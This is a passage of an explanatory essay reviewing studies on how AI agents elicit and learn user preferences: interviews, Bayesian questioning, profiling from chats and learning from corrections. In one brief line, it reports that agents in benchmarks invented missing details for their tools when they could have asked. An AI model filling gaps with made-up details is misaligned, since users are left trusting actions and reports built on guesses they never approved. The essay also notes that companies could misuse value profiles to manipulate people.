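A language model can get around this by making up its own questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with 388 people. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for people to judge. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then judged new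 cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers. The researchers called the interview method generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm this for the stolen bread. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. For email addresses, the paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

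Later tests show that models don't automatically ask good questions. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 leading models on ten tasks and found that 29% of simple attempts to personalise an answer fit the user's preferences less well than a generic answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes benchmarks in which models asked too few clarifying questions, and agents tended to invent missing details for their tools instead of asking.

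### What five questions add

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a more systematic method called CAPE. It first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks each new user the question that should reveal the most about their whole profile, updates its estimates using Bayes' rule and picks the next question. For example, CAPE may ask next about formal definitions if a user strongly dislikes a conversational tone, or about humour if they like one. After five questions, it predicts all the user's preferences, including ones it never asked about, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

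The researchers scored an answer written with no information about the user as 0% and one written with the user's full profile as 100%. The ranges cover medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems.

| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask useful questions | 5 | 18–31% |
| Same model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 5 | 55–76% |
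| Average preferences of other people | 0 | 72–82% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77–87% |

Most surprisingly, the average did well without any questions. CAPE's five questions added only four to six points on each type of problem, so a preset based on what most people want would have provided most of the benefit with no effort from the user. Choosing the questions carefully also mattered less than knowing which preferences go together, since six random questions worked about as well as five chosen ones.

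The users in this test were simulated and answered consistently, which real people often don't. The small model was also far weaker than today's best models, so its low score is weak evidence of how well current agents ask questions. The average was a good match partly because each simulated user cared about only two to four of the 15 or so preferences CAPE considered. It would fit someone with unusual values less well.

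### Feeling understood

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions from an AI assistant before it made recommendations. For two of the three decisions, the recommendations broke a requirement written on the participant's screen.

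| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and accepted more of its responses, whether right or wrong. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than in other parts (43%). An example of a mistake in another part is when the assistant asks whether the user wants to install the lock themselves, respects the answer, and then recommends a lock that arrives after the deadline.

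Some of the extra acceptance was justified. People who had answered questions asked for changes to suit their tastes 11% of the time, compared with 19% for those who hadn't, presumably because the response already suited them. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal response. Participants also wouldn't have to use the results. Still, a flight agent that asks about price and time should probably check its own booking against the user's other requirements, because the user may no longer check them.

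When an agent asks the questions, whoever designed it largely controls which topics come up. In an interview like GPT-4's, though, the user can answer at any length and bring up other topics. Users can reread their answers but may not be able to see what the agent concluded from them. This is a particular problem with a method like CAPE, which fills in preferences the user never mentioned. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response depends on such guesses and letting users correct them.

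People also differ in how they like an agent to ask them questions. According to *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), responses to an agent's questions varied more between people than between tasks. The researchers had three people use their system for three days, then showed them the profile it had built of how they liked to be asked. An agent could show users its estimate of their priorities in the same way.

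### Drafting presets from a person's own conversations

Some users have already told an AI system a lot about themselves. A company could have a model use a person's past chats or bookings to draft a few presets for them to choose from, much as Claude drafted prompts from the choices of Ellis and Huang's subjects.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well such drafts can represent people. Twenty people chatted casually with an AI companion for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each, and filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. An AI then answered five questions on each person's behalf. One was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the person had written the other three. The AI answered each question as four different personas, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them on a scale from 1 to 6,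 without knowing which persona had written it.

| What the persona was based on | Average rating, converted to a 0–100% scale |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 35% |

The chats had only a small advantage over the questionnaire, about a fifth of a point on the six-point scale. Part of it may have come from style, because the persona based on chats could copy someone's tone and mention their hobbies, and participants gave a single rating for content and style together. An agent that books flights needs the right priorities but doesn't need to sound like the user.

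Participants compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the AI's predictions of those answers from the chats. Without knowing which was which, 75% preferred the one based on their own answers. The AI's predictions were within one point of the person's answer 64% of the time and exactly right 30% of the time. One participant laughed that the AI had cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.

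The AI also treated silence as a lack of interest. One man gave himself 5 out of 6 for caring about his country's security and stability, but the AI gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading its explanation, he decided the AI was right. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. If people adjust their views to match a preset, they will report a better fit even though the preset hasn't improved.

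Yun and colleagues warn that a company could use this understanding to manipulate people, which they call "weaponized empathy". By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 17 were worried about companies profiling users' values. Chats also reveal things about people who never agreed to take part, such as a mother's politics or a roommate's habits. The participants were all in their twenties and came through the researchers' own networks, so other people might react differently.

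This method gives the user more personal options but leaves a lot of power with the company, which decides what data to use and which drafts to show. In the study, participants could easily inspect the AI's conclusions by opening its stated reasons for each predicted answer and, in another display, the parts of their chats it had used. A commercial version would also need to let users delete conclusions.

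### Learning from corrections

An agent can also start with a preset and improve it as the user objects to particular decisions. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent to organise university seminars, which involves inviting speakers, chasing those who don't reply and settling on dates. It starts with six rules that the researchers wrote, including one on when to stop following up with someone who never answers. The user can read, add, edit or delete rules at any time.

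At each step, the agent picks the rules that seem relevant, proposes a plan and drafts the emails, and the user approves or changes them. If a speaker raises something the rules don't cover, such as asking to present over Zoom, the agent stops and asks the user. If the user replies that Zoom is allowed, the agent adds this as a new rule and applies it when the next speaker asks. It also summarises the user's smaller edits, such as a different greeting or date format, and uses them in later drafts.

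Ten people tried the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their average comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7. Comfort with letting it send emails without approval stayed lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3. They also became more willing to rely on the agent and felt it reflected their values somewhat better on the second day. One participant said, "I edited fewer times this time."

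They remained wary of letting the agent send emails to clear up a misunderstanding, because such emails deal with things that no plan or rule covers. That seems sensible, since past corrections are least likely to help in these cases.

Two organisers also used the system for three real events, each with six to 11 invited speakers, and approved every action themselves. Both found it useful, but one said real life was complex enough to need more practice runs with simulated speakers.

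The study measured comfort more than fit. It had no comparison group that used only the original rules or wrote all its instructions in advance, so the improvement may partly reflect people getting used to the system. All the participants used AI daily, and every task was about scheduling. In separate tests, the agent's method for spotting situations the rules didn't cover was right 93% of the time. Picking the relevant rules was harder, and the best version scored 0.70 on a measure where 1 means it always picked exactly the rules users had approved.

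A correction can also be hard to interpret. Suppose Balanced books flight D, and the user changes the booking to B. Flight B is cheaper and faster than D but less clean, so the agent could reasonably conclude that emissions matter less to this user than it had assumed. But it could also conclude that the user wants the cheapest flight, and book flight A next time. That would produce a loss of 0.095, more than six times the loss from the original mistake. If the agent writes its conclusion down as a rule, as *DoubleAgents* does, the user at least has a chance to reject it.

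A correctly learned preference can still do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether language models ignore remembered preferences that are irrelevant to the current request. In one of the simpler settings, people did so 86% of the time, while models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. In one version of the test, more capable models did worse, perhaps because they pay closer attention to everything they are given. If a user once chose a cheap flight for a weekend away, an agent might therefore book them an equally cheap flight with a long layover for a job interview.

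Learning from corrections leaves the user with the most control of all these methods, because the user sees real decisions and can overrule them. But it works only if the user notices mistakes, which people often fail to do, and the agent may take their silence as approval. Showing the agent's second choice next to each booking, with its price and travel time, would give users more chances to correct the agent.
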